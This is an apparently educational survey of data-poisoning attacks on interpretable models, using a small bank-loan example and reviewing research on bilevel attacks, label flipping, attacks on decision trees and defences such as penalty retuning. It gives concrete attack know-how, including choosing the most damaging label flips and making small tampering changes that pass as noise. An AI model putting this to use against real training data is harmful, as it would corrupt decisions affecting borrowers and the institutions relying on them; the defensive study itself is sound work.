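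The prediction is reliable only if training has a single best set of weights. If two sets fit the corrupted data equally well, the attacker cannot tell which one the bank will use. Ridge regression and many versions of logistic regression avoid this by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With this penalty, exactly one set of weights minimises the loss.

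### Four loans and ten possible attacks

Suppose the bank has only four past loans and one feature, $x$, which measures a borrower's savings relative to the average. The label $y$ is 1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if the borrower defaulted.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C | Loan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, $x$ | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Label, $y$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The bank fits a ridge regression without an intercept. It chooses the weight $w$ that minimises $\sum (y - wx)^2 + \lambda w^2$, and predicts repayment if $wx$ is positive. Setting the derivative to zero gives

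$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the numerator is $3+1+1+2 = 7$ and the denominator is $15 + 1 = 16$, so $w = 7/16$. The model predicts all four outcomes correctly. If an attacker made $w$ negative, every prediction would reverse.

Flipping a label changes that loan's contribution to the numerator from $|x|$ to $-|x|$. An attacker with a budget of two flips has four single flips and six pairs to choose from:

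| Flipped labels | New $w$ | Predictions reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/16 | No |
| B | 5/16 | No |
| C | 5/16 | No |
| D | 3/16 | No |
| A and B | −1/16 | Yes |
| A and C | −1/16 | Yes |
| A and D | −3/16 | Yes |
| B and C | 3/16 | No |
| B and D | 1/16 | No |
| C and D | 1/16 | No |

Flipping a single label never reverses the sign of $w$. Flipping two labels reverses it for three of the six possible pairs, all of which include loan A, at $x = -3$. An attacker who flips two labels at random would therefore succeed half the time, while one who solves the bilevel problem always succeeds.

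Loan A matters most because a label's influence on the model is proportional to its feature. Differentiating the formula for $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_i} = \frac{x_i}{\sum x^2 + \lambda} = \frac{x_i}{16}$$

Flipping a label changes it by 2, which moves $w$ by $|x_i|/8$. This is 3/8 for loan A and 1/8 for loans B and C. A linear model therefore gives extra influence to the labels of unusual borrowers, and an attacker can look for such borrowers. In a decision tree's leaf, by contrast, every label counts as one vote.

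### Adding a fifth loan

An outsider who cannot change the bank's records might instead take out a loan and default on it. Suppose this borrower can present any level of savings $z$ between −3 and 3. The new label is −1, and the bank's weight becomes

$$w(z) = \frac{7 - z}{16 + z^2}$$

The lowest weight in this range is 0.16, at $z = 3$, where a borrower with high savings defaults. An attacker who starts at $z = 2$ and keeps moving in the direction that lowers $w$ reaches this point. Starting from $z = -2$, the same method stops at $z = -3$, where $w$ is 0.40. It cannot reach $z = 3$ because $w$ rises to a peak of 0.47 at about $z = -1.06$. The point at $z = -3$ is a local optimum because every small move away from it weakens the attack, although a much stronger attack exists elsewhere.

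Retraining matters even more if the borrower can claim any amount of savings. With $w$ held at 7/16, the squared error on the new loan grows without limit as $z$ increases, so an attacker who ignored retraining would make $z$ as large as possible. That would be the wrong choice, because once the bank retrains, $w$ reaches its lowest value, −0.033, at about $z = 15.1$. At $z = 100$ it is back up to −0.009, because the model can fit such a distant example with a tiny weight.

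### Deriving the hypergradient

The attacker can try many values of $z$ when there is only one new loan and one feature, but needs the hypergradient when there are dozens of each. The hypergradient gives the direction in which to move all the corrupted values at once. It is hard to compute because $\hat w$ is the result of a training run and usually has no formula to differentiate.

The implicit function theorem gets around this. Let $z$ now stand for all the values that the attacker controls. At the trained weights, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

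$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(\hat w(z), z) = 0$$

This holds for every $z$, so the left side does not change as $z$ changes, and its total derivative is zero as well:

$$\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\; \frac{d\hat w}{dz} + \partial_z \nabla_w \mathcal{L} = 0$$

Solving for $d\hat w/dz$ and applying the chain rule to the validation loss gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_z L = -\,(\partial_z \nabla_w \mathcal{L})^{\top}\, (\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\, \nabla_w L$$

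The mixed derivative $\partial_z \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ measures how a change in the corrupted data alters the training gradient. The inverse Hessian of the training loss (the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives) converts that alteration into a shift in the trained weights. The validation gradient $\nabla_w L$ measures how much that shift raises the loss on clean examples.

For the fifth loan at $z = 2$, the trained weight is $5/20 = 0.25$. Halving the training loss leaves its minimum in the same place and gives a Hessian of $16 + z^2 = 20$ and a mixed derivative of $1 + 2wz = 2$. The weight therefore changes at a rate of $-2/20 = -0.1$ per unit of $z$. Suppose the only validation example is a borrower with $x = 1$ who repaid. The validation loss is $(1-w)^2$ and its gradient is $-2(1-w) = -1.5$. The hypergradient is $-0.1 \times -1.5 = 0.15$, so a small increase in $z$ raises the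 validation loss at a rate of $0.15$ per unit of $z$.

The formula holds if the training gradient changes smoothly with both the weights and the data, training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and the Hessian is invertible there. For a convex loss, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets these conditions because the penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) uses a more general condition, under which the hypergradient exists if each training step is a smooth contraction. Such a step brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor.

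Some readable models meet the conditions only part of the time. The lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, sets many weights to exactly zero. Its weights change smoothly while the same features stay in the model, but the derivative can jump when a feature enters or leaves. Xiao and colleagues still attacked the lasso with gradient steps in 2015. Ordinary decision trees have no useful hypergradient, because most small changes to the data leave their splits unchanged and the rest change them abruptly.

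### Attacks based on the conditions for optimal training

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this kind of derivative to add a harmful example to an SVM's training set. An SVM's training examples fall into three groups. Those well on the correct side of the boundary have no influence on the model, those exactly on the margin have some, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side have the maximum. As long as no example changes group, the solution varies smoothly with the position of the added example, and the conditions for an optimal SVM give the derivative of the solution with respect to that position.

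The attack copies an example from the class it is meant to harm, flips the label, and moves the copy in small steps that raise the validation loss. After each step, an incremental algorithm updates the SVM without retraining it from scratch. The steps have to be small because a large one could move examples between groups and make the derivative wrong. The attack can also stall if the copy ends up well on the correct side of the boundary for its new label, because it then stops influencing the model and moving it slightly has no effect.

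Mei and Zhu generalised the approach to convex learners that satisfy some regularity conditions. They replaced the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the trained weights must satisfy. For ridge or logistic regression without further constraints, the only condition is that the training gradient is zero. The attack takes a gradient step in the data, moves any forbidden value back to the nearest permitted one, retrains the model and repeats. Unlike Biggio and colleagues, who moved one example at a time, Mei and Zhu could change the whole training set at once.

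For a model with $p$ weights, inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. A ten-class linear model of 784-pixel images has 7,840 weights, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a scoring system with ten weights has only 100 entries, so inverting it is trivial. The models that are easiest to read therefore also take the least computation to attack in this way, as long as their weights can vary continuously.

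For larger models, Muñoz-González and colleagues describe solving the single linear system $(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\,v = \nabla_w L$ instead of computing the full inverse Hessian. The conjugate gradient method solves this system using repeated Hessian-vector products, and the difference between two gradients approximates each product. But the hypergradient is still accurate only if training has converged closely, which can take a long time for a large model.

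### Differentiating through the training steps

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating training as a fixed number of gradient steps. Each step is a formula, so the attacker can differentiate the whole sequence with the chain rule, as software does when it trains a neural network.

The fifth loan shows how quickly this can work. Suppose $z = 2$, training starts at $w = 0$, and each step moves $w$ by 0.025 times the gradient of the halved training loss. Each step therefore replaces $w$ with $0.5w + 0.125$, which halves the distance to the final value of 0.25. The table compares the derivative after a few steps with its exact value.

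| Training steps | $w$ | Derivative of $w$ with respect to $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.188 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 0.242 | −0.089 |
| 10 | 0.250 | −0.099 |
| Fully trained | 0.250 | −0.100 |

A single step gives the correct direction, and ten steps give almost the exact size. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps in their experiments.

Differentiating through training normally requires storing the weights from every step, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Back-gradient optimisation instead starts from the final weights and reverses the training steps one at a time, recovering the earlier weights as it needs them. This works only if each step is smooth and reversible, as in gradient descent with a fixed step size.

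Concept bottleneck models are neural networks, so their training loss is not convex and the attacker cannot assume that training has a single best set of weights. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, consider the full bilevel problem intractable for deep networks. They differentiate through only two training steps and average the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, which they periodically restart from new random weights. Without this averaging, the poisoned images worked against one network but not against a newly trained one. Computing 500 poisoned images took about six hours on a graphics processor. The attack targeted single images, and the experiments used ordinary image classifiers rather than concept bottleneck models.

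All these gradient methods can stop at a local optimum. Grazzi and colleagues prove that their method reaches a point where the hypergradient is close to zero, and bound the number of training examples it has to process. But the fifth loan's hypergradient is also zero at $z = -1.06$, where adding that loan improves the model. In practice, attackers run the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

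An attack can also fail because the attacker models the victim's training wrongly. Most attacks treat the penalty $\lambda$ as fixed, but a bank might choose it again each time it retrains its model. Moreira Costa and colleagues describe a study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues in which the learner did this. As the number of poisoned examples grew, the chosen penalty rose and pushed the weights towards zero, which limited how far the attacker could distort them.

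### Turning two problems into one

Once the optimality conditions have replaced the inner problem, the attacker can treat the data and the weights as variables of a single problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. For the fifth loan, this problem is

$$\max_{z,\,w}\; (1-w)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (16+z^2)\,w = 7 - z, \quad -3 \leq z \leq 3$$

The constraint permits only weights that the bank would actually learn. It contains the product $z^2 w$, which makes the problem non-convex.

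Suvak and colleagues, in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, solved such a problem to local optimality. According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, this produced stronger attacks than the earlier gradient method in almost every case. Their method did not handle categorical features well. If a borrower's housing can be "owned", "rented" or "with family", the usual encoding gives each option its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A solver that treats these columns as ordinary numbers may return 0.4 for "owned" and 0.6 for "rented". Suvak and colleagues tried rounding such answers to real categories but found no improvement, so they left the categories fixed.

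Guedes-Ayala and colleagues represented the choice of category with yes-or-no variables, which turns the attack into a mixed-integer problem. The commercial solver Gurobi could find the optimal attack only for one poisoned example with at most two numerical and two categorical features. Three poisoned examples slowed it greatly, and on data sets of the size used in earlier work it made no progress beyond its starting calculation. The researchers therefore used an approximate method that optimises the numerical features in batches, then tries giving each poisoned example the categories with the highest weights and those with the lowest. It keeps a change only if it increases the model's error. Their models predict numbers, such as house prices, but a credit model with categorical features would pose the same difficulty.

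Some solvers can also bound how much better an undiscovered attack might be. A global solver divides the range of possible values into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the attacker's loss in each. It discards any box whose bound is below the loss from the best attack found so far, then subdivides the rest. If the highest remaining bound falls to the loss from the best attack found, that attack is optimal.

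Moreira Costa and colleagues reformulated the attack on logistic regression to make these ceilings tighter. The condition for optimal training contains the logistic curve $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ for every example, where $\theta$ is the model's score with its sign reversed for positive examples. This curve is neither convex nor concave, which makes good ceilings hard to compute. They replace each value of the curve with a new variable $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and use the inequality

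$$\ln(1+e^{\theta}) + \alpha \ln \alpha + (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha) - \alpha\theta \;\geq\; 0$$

The two sides are equal only when $\alpha = \sigma(\theta)$, so one extra constraint, that the left sides of all these inequalities sum to at most zero, forces every $\alpha$ to take its correct value. The condition for optimal training also lets us rewrite this sum as a convex function, which solvers handle well. After another change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two variables.

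On eight data sets, with a one-hour limit per problem, this version gave much lower upper bounds than the direct one, but proving an attack optimal remained difficult. The solver needs bounds on every variable, and those on the poisoned examples stayed wide even after extra calculations. Finding a good attack was far easier. A local solver with five random starts took less than a second on average for seven data sets, and from 8 to 68 seconds for the largest.

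| Approach | Training it can handle | Main cost | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from optimality conditions (Biggio and colleagues; Mei and Zhu) | Convex | Accurate retraining and a linear system at each step | At best a local optimum |
| Differentiating through training (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | Smooth, reversible gradient steps | Grows with the number of steps | At best a local optimum, with an approximate gradient |
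| Two steps at a time (Huang and colleagues) | Deep networks | Many networks trained side by side | None |
| Single problem, local solver (Moreira Costa and colleagues) | Convex and smooth | Usually under a second | At best a local optimum |
| Single problem, global solver (Moreira Costa and colleagues) | Convex and smooth | Up to an hour, often without a proof of optimality | A numerical ceiling on the attacker's loss |

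### Labels cannot change gradually

Gradient methods change values by small amounts, so they cannot directly optimise a label that records only whether a loan was repaid. Biggio et al., Muñoz-González et al. and Moreira Costa et al. therefore choose the labels of the added examples in advance and optimise only the features. Mei and Zhu left changes to class labels for future work. Choosing the labels in advance suits an outsider who submits new records, but not an employee who can edit only the outcome column. An employee who flips the labels of three loans out of 100 can choose from 161,700 sets. For 30 loans out of 1,000 there are about $10^{57}$ sets, and each produces its own trained model.

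One way to avoid checking them all is relaxation, which temporarily allows fractional flips. Let $t_i$ be the fraction of label $i$ that the attacker flips, so that the label becomes $y_i(1-2t_i)$, and limit the sum of the fractions to the budget. For the four original loans,

$$w = \frac{7 - 2\sum |x_i|\,t_i}{16}, \qquad 0 \leq t_i \leq 1$$

In the relaxed problem, the fewest flips that bring $w$ down to zero are 1.25, all of loan A and a quarter of loan D. A real attacker cannot flip a quarter of a label. Rounding down to loan A alone leaves $w$ at 1/16, and rounding up to both loans gives −3/16. The relaxed answer is still useful to the bank because any real attack is also allowed in the relaxed problem. No real attack can therefore succeed with fewer than 1.25 flips, so one flip is not enough.

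The relaxed problem can still be hard to solve. In ridge regression with fixed features, the weights are a linear function of the labels, so the squared validation loss is a convex function of the fractions. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region, and if the budget is a whole number, each label is either flipped or left unchanged at every corner. The relaxed problem therefore has an optimal solution that needs no rounding, but finding it means searching a huge number of corners, many of which may be local optima.

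In logistic regression, a fractional label can represent a probability of repayment. The hypergradient formula shows that a small change in label $i$ shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1} x_i$. As in the example with four loans, the labels of unusual borrowers tend to have the most influence. An attacker can rank the labels by their estimated effect on the validation loss and flip those at the top. The ranking is only approximate, because a complete flip is a large change and each flip alters the effect of the next.

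If the model predicts a number instead of a class, the attacker can alter the recorded values by small amounts. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, the attacker shifts the responses of real data points within a total budget. The form of the attack depends on how these shifts are counted against the budget. Mei and Zhu used 101 years of records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, which show a decline of about 0.1 days a year. Their attacker wants to hide this warming trend.

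An attack that minimises the sum of the squared changes alters almost every year slightly. To remove a decline of 0.1 days a year, it changes values by at most five days, with the largest changes at the two ends of the record. An attack that minimises the sum of the absolute changes alters only one year, at one end, but by roughly 170 days. Someone looking at the data would notice that value immediately, whereas the small changes could easily pass as ordinary variation.

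For discrete changes, the attacker can also search greedily, making the most damaging single change, then the next, until the budget runs out. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, identify a family of NP-hard attacks for which greedy algorithms have theoretical guarantees. In these problems the attacker's gain is submodular, meaning that a change never adds more to it after other changes than it would have added before them. If extra changes also never reduce the gain, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the maximum. The number of prediction errors is not always submodular. On the four loans, flipping one label causes no errors, but flipping a second can reverse every prediction.

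## How much computed attacks damage linear models

Computed attacks can raise a linear model's error close to that of guessing, but on some data sets the best known attacks barely affect it. The damage depends on how well the classes are separated, how extreme the attacker's examples can be, and whether the learner adjusts its settings in response. Nearly all the experiments give the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm.

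### Chosen flips against random flips

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker can damage an SVM by flipping labels alone. The study drew 500 training examples and 500 test examples from each of five public two-class data sets, and trained SVMs with straight and with curved boundaries. When 20% of the training labels were flipped, four computed attacks raised the test error close to 50%, the error rate of guessing on balanced classes. Random flips and two simple rules for selecting labels raised it to hardly 30%. On artificial data with a parabola as the true boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 2.5% to 21.75%.

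The four attacks approximate the bilevel problem in different ways. Alfa looks for flipped labels that the original model fits badly but a newly trained model would fit well. The attack and the training then both minimise the new model's loss on the flipped labels, so the two nested problems become one minimisation. Alfa-cr lets the labels take fractional values, follows the gradient and rounds the result. Alfa-tilt seeks flips that rotate the boundary as far as possible from its original angle. The fourth attack builds sets of flips that do more harm together than separately, and retrains the SVM to test each change. It did the most damage overall but took much longer, and alfa and alfa-tilt matched it on two of the data sets.

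One of the simple rules flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary, much as Mazuelas and Álvarez did in their tests of boosting. This rule worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against SVMs with curved boundaries. The computed attacks did similar damage to both, so a straight boundary did not clearly protect a model. But these SVMs had only 500 training examples for up to 124 features. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model with a few weights and thousands of examples would be damaged as much.

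### Labels chosen again in every training round

Some attackers can interfere during training, for example in federated learning, where many participants compute updates to a shared model from their own data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the current weights and controls the labels of some examples in each round. The attacker flips the labels that most reduce the inner product between the poisoned and clean training gradients, so that each step improves the model as little as possible or makes it worse.

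For logistic regression, this choice requires no search through combinations. Each label contributes its own separate term to the gradient, so the effect of one flip does not depend on the others. Let $\Delta_c$ be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to the weights of class $c$. Changing the label of an example $x$ from $y$ to $c$ reduces the inner product in proportion to

$$\Gamma = \Delta_c \cdot x - \Delta_y \cdot x$$

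The attacker finds the most harmful replacement label for each example, ranks the examples by $\Gamma$ and flips as many as the budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other flips within the budget reduce the inner product further in that round. The proof does not cover the whole training run, where a less harmful flip now might allow more damage later.

Averaged over six runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered the accuracy of logistic regression more than the same number of random flips. Changing 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The attack also worked on a small neural network.

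The harm depends on how many labels the attacker can choose from. Flipping a tenth of the labels in half of the data changes 5% of all labels, as does flipping every label in a twentieth of the data, but only the first approach lets the attacker pick out the most harmful examples. In a test on the digits 0 and 1, wider access often harmed the model more than a higher flip rate with the same total number of flips.

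This attacker can change the false labels as the model changes, so it is more powerful than an employee who edits the bank's outcome column once. The experiments therefore do not measure how much damage fixed false labels would do at a 5% rate.

### A cheaper attack that ignores the learner

Gradient-based bilevel attacks retrain the model many times. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) ask whether attacks on linear classifiers need this retraining, and propose one that never trains the model. It chooses a class to damage, finds where that class's examples are densest, and adds new examples there with a different class's label. Against the bank, it would add records that look like typical repaid loans but are labeled "defaulted".

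To measure density at a candidate point $x_p$, the attack compares it with $n$ real examples $x_i$ of the chosen class:

$$P(x_p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the average distance between pairs of these examples. The score is high when many of them lie close to $x_p$. The attack blends a few randomly chosen images and adjusts only their proportions, which leaves far fewer values to adjust than the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image. Blending 15 images was enough on MNIST, and 30 worked best on CIFAR-10. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but not the training set itself.

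Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using two pairs of digits and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The attack lowered test accuracy about as much as the gradient-based bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the model's penalty on large weights was weak. It was also much faster. The table shows how long each method took to compute enough examples to make up 20% of the training set.

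| Data | Model | Bilevel attack | Density attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 123–168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 261–459 seconds | 11 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear SVM | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 1.8–4.9 hours | 7–9 seconds |

These results are weaker evidence against the bilevel formulation than they seem. The slower attacks follow gradients and can stop at a local optimum, although Cinà and colleagues describe them as exact. A global optimum would do at least as much damage on the attacker's validation data as any other permitted attack. Where the density attack did better, the slower search had probably missed the global optimum, or a higher validation loss had not produced more test errors.

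The density attack's formula does not include the model, so an attacker cannot use it to target one applicant's prediction or a particular weight, or to estimate the damage in advance. In a two-dimensional illustration, the attack placed its example far from the point that would have raised the validation loss most. Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers for future work.

The experiments also favored this attack, because models with 784 or 3,072 weights, trained on at most 500 examples, can fit false labels even in the middle of a class. Small readable models might lose less accuracy. The attack's speed would also matter less for them, since bilevel attacks on them are already quick to compute.

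### When the learner retunes its penalty

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that experiments with a fixed penalty on large weights overstate the damage, because a learner with some trusted data could adjust the penalty. They add this adjustment to the outer problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \lambda, w)$$

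The attacker chooses the poisoned examples $D_p$ to raise the loss on a trusted validation set $D_{\text{val}}$, while the learner chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$ to lower that loss. In each round, the algorithm trains the model and uses hypergradients to adjust $D_p$ and $\lambda$ by a small step toward these opposing goals. The attacker knows the trusted set and how the learner will use it.

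Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and the attacker replaced up to 1,750 of them (35%). The trusted set had 500 examples for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They compared four ways of setting the penalty and repeated every experiment ten times with different data splits.

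| Penalty | Test error without an attack | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Very large and fixed | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Retuned on trusted data | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately |

Under heavy poisoning, the retuned penalty stopped rising, and the retuned model did about as well as the one with a very large fixed penalty. On clean data, the retuned model had lower error. An earlier study found the lasso and ridge penalties very vulnerable to poisoning, but it kept the penalty strength constant.

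Retuning reduced the damage by similar amounts with the ridge and lasso penalties. A stronger penalty helps when a model has several weights and the penalty shrinks the distorted ones more than the others. It would not repair the model in the example with four loans, because it would shrink the single weight without changing its sign, and the predictions would stay reversed.

Poisoning also changed which features had the largest weights, which matters to anyone who reads a model to learn what drives its decisions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the top features before and after each attack using Kuncheva's consistency index:

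$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the size of each top list and $r$ is the number of features on both lists. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. For example, it is 0.47 if two lists of 40 MNIST pixels share 20. The index fell as poisoning increased on all three data sets, with or without a penalty. The lists were generally more stable with a retuned penalty than with none, but less stable than with a very large one. A retuned model can therefore keep much of its accuracy while its top list is misleading about which features matter.

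The method depends on trusted data. Ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned records would not work as well, because every validation split would contain poison. A larger trusted set is not always better, since this attacker can use it too. Under retuning, smaller sets gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher error on CIFAR-10. A bank with 500 trusted loan records could also train a scoring system with a few weights on those records alone.

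### Why some data sets are hard to poison

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression. The attacker knew everything about the learner and could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. The four attacks usually did similar damage on the same data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets. The table gives the result of the strongest attack on the SVM.

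| Data | Clean error | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or ordinary e-mail) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
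| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the scores the clean model gives to examples. "Separation" is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and "spread" is the standard deviation of scores within a class. The "permitted range" is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned example could have. Both ratios are high for the data sets that resisted the attacks and very low for the Enron e-mails. Logistic regression showed nearly the same pattern, with increases ranging from 1.8 to 33.1 points.

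Low error on clean data does not mean a model is hard to poison. Suya and colleagues made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of e-mails nearest the decision boundary. This cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2% but left the model just as easy to poison.

A theorem by Suya and colleagues for models with one feature helps to explain the pattern. They assume that the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. They also require the SVM's only weight to be +1 or −1, so the attacker can either move the threshold or reverse the rule. They prove that the best attack puts all its examples at the two ends of the permitted range, with labels that contradict the clean model.

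If the class averages are four units apart, the clean error is 2.28%. With a 3% budget, the attacker can move the threshold by only 0.12 units, which raises the error to 2.36%. The threshold moves so little because the SVM's hinge loss has a constant slope on the wrong side, so a distant example moves the threshold no more than a nearby one. Reversing the rule would raise the error to 97.7%, but the reversed rule's average loss on the clean examples is about 2.9 higher. The poisoned examples can outweigh this only if the permitted values extend about 96 units either side of the midpoint. If the class averages are one unit apart, 27 units are enough.

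A real SVM can also shrink its weights, which this theorem does not allow. The evidence from real data is a correlation across seven data sets, two of which are nearly the same. The Adult records fit the pattern only because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios on test examples that the clean model classified correctly. On the full test set, the ratios for Adult matched the error after poisoning but not the increase in error.

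One experiment changed the permitted range but left the separation and spread almost unchanged. A filter that rejected extreme training examples raised the last ratio for Enron from 0.01 to 0.11, and the damage fell from 31.9 to 25.6 points. This supports the idea that the range matters. Most of the damage remained, presumably because the two classes were still poorly separated.

### A floor under the worst case

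A successful attack proves that the worst possible damage is at least as large as the damage it caused, apart from sampling error in the test set. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one may exist. If Xiao and colleagues had tried only random flips and the two simple rules, they would have greatly underestimated the damage the same number of flips could do.

The same caution applies to data sets that seem hard to poison. Four attacks did similarly little damage on MNIST, which is better evidence than one weak result, but all four could have missed the same stronger attack. The benefit of retuning the penalty is also uncertain, because the evidence for it is that an attack did less damage than before. That attack follows gradients while the learner's penalty keeps changing, so it may have missed more harmful examples.

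A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, but only for the learner it was run against. Damage measured on a model with a fixed penalty is not a lower bound for a bank that retunes its penalty. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every permitted corruption, including those that nobody has tried.

Suya and colleagues prove one such ceiling for linear models. The poisoned model minimises the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples, so its total cannot exceed what the clean model would score on the same data. The hinge loss is never smaller than the share of errors, so for a budget $\epsilon$ this gives

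$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\leq\; \text{clean hinge loss} + \epsilon\,(1 + \text{permitted range})$$

The ceiling can be far above the real worst case. In the one-feature example with averages four units apart, suppose the permitted values extend five units either side of the midpoint, a range of 10. The clean hinge loss is 0.083, so with a 3% budget the ceiling is $0.083 + 0.03 \times 11$, or about 41%. The best possible attack raises the error to only 2.36%.

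## Attacks on decision trees, where gradients are missing

An attacker can poison a decision tree without gradients by trying label flips one at a time and regrowing the tree after each. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2025) used this approach to flip 10% of the training labels in four data sets, which lowered the accuracy of small random forests on clean test data by 8 to 25 percentage points. The paper did not test the attack on a standalone tree short enough to read.

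### Why trees have no hypergradient

The hypergradient formula requires a trained model that changes smoothly with the data, but a tree either stays the same or changes abruptly. If the bank's leaf of five borrowers cannot split further, its prediction changes only when a third label flips. If one borrower's income changes gradually, the best split also stays in place until another split scores better, and the algorithm then rebuilds everything below it.

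The gradient methods that work for linear models do not work for greedily trained decision trees. An attacker cannot replace training with its optimality conditions, because greedy training does not minimise a single loss over the whole tree and so has no zero-gradient condition. Differentiating through the training steps also fails, because each step picks the best split from a list, and the derivative of that choice is zero almost everywhere.

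The attacker's problem still has two levels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, describe a set of chosen flips by a list $u$ of zeros and ones, with a one for each flipped label. In slightly different notation, the attacker solves

$$\max_{u \in \{0,1\}^n}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, T(D_u)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i u_i = k$$

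where $D_u$ is the training set after the flips, $T$ is the learning algorithm and $k$ is the budget. Paudice and colleagues wrote this for linear classifiers, but nothing in it requires $T$ to be smooth. Calzavara and colleagues argue that the missing gradient rules out a traditional bilevel formulation. It does rule out the usual ways of solving one, which leaves a combinatorial search. With 1,000 examples and ten flips, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets to choose from.

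Earlier researchers could only test trees indirectly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) called gradient-based poisoning of random forests infeasible and mentioned no other known attack on them. Its experiments took images of handwritten digits poisoned to attack linear models and SVMs, then added them to the training data of forests with 100 trees. The forests were "quite robust", even when poison made up 20% of the data. This is weak evidence about the worst case, because the images weren't designed to harm a forest.

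### Greedy search and its cost

Paudice and colleagues proposed a greedy search that flips each label in turn, retrains the model, records the validation loss and restores the label. After trying every label, it keeps the most harmful flip and repeats until the flip budget runs out. For ten flips among 1,000 examples, this takes about 10,000 training runs.

In experiments with linear classifiers trained on only 100 examples, flipping 20 of the labels multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten digits. Larger data sets take much more computation to attack. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, the search must grow about 2.5 million trees. An attacker can save time by accepting the first flip that lowers accuracy, but if that means trying a tenth of the examples in each round, the search must still grow about 250,000 trees.

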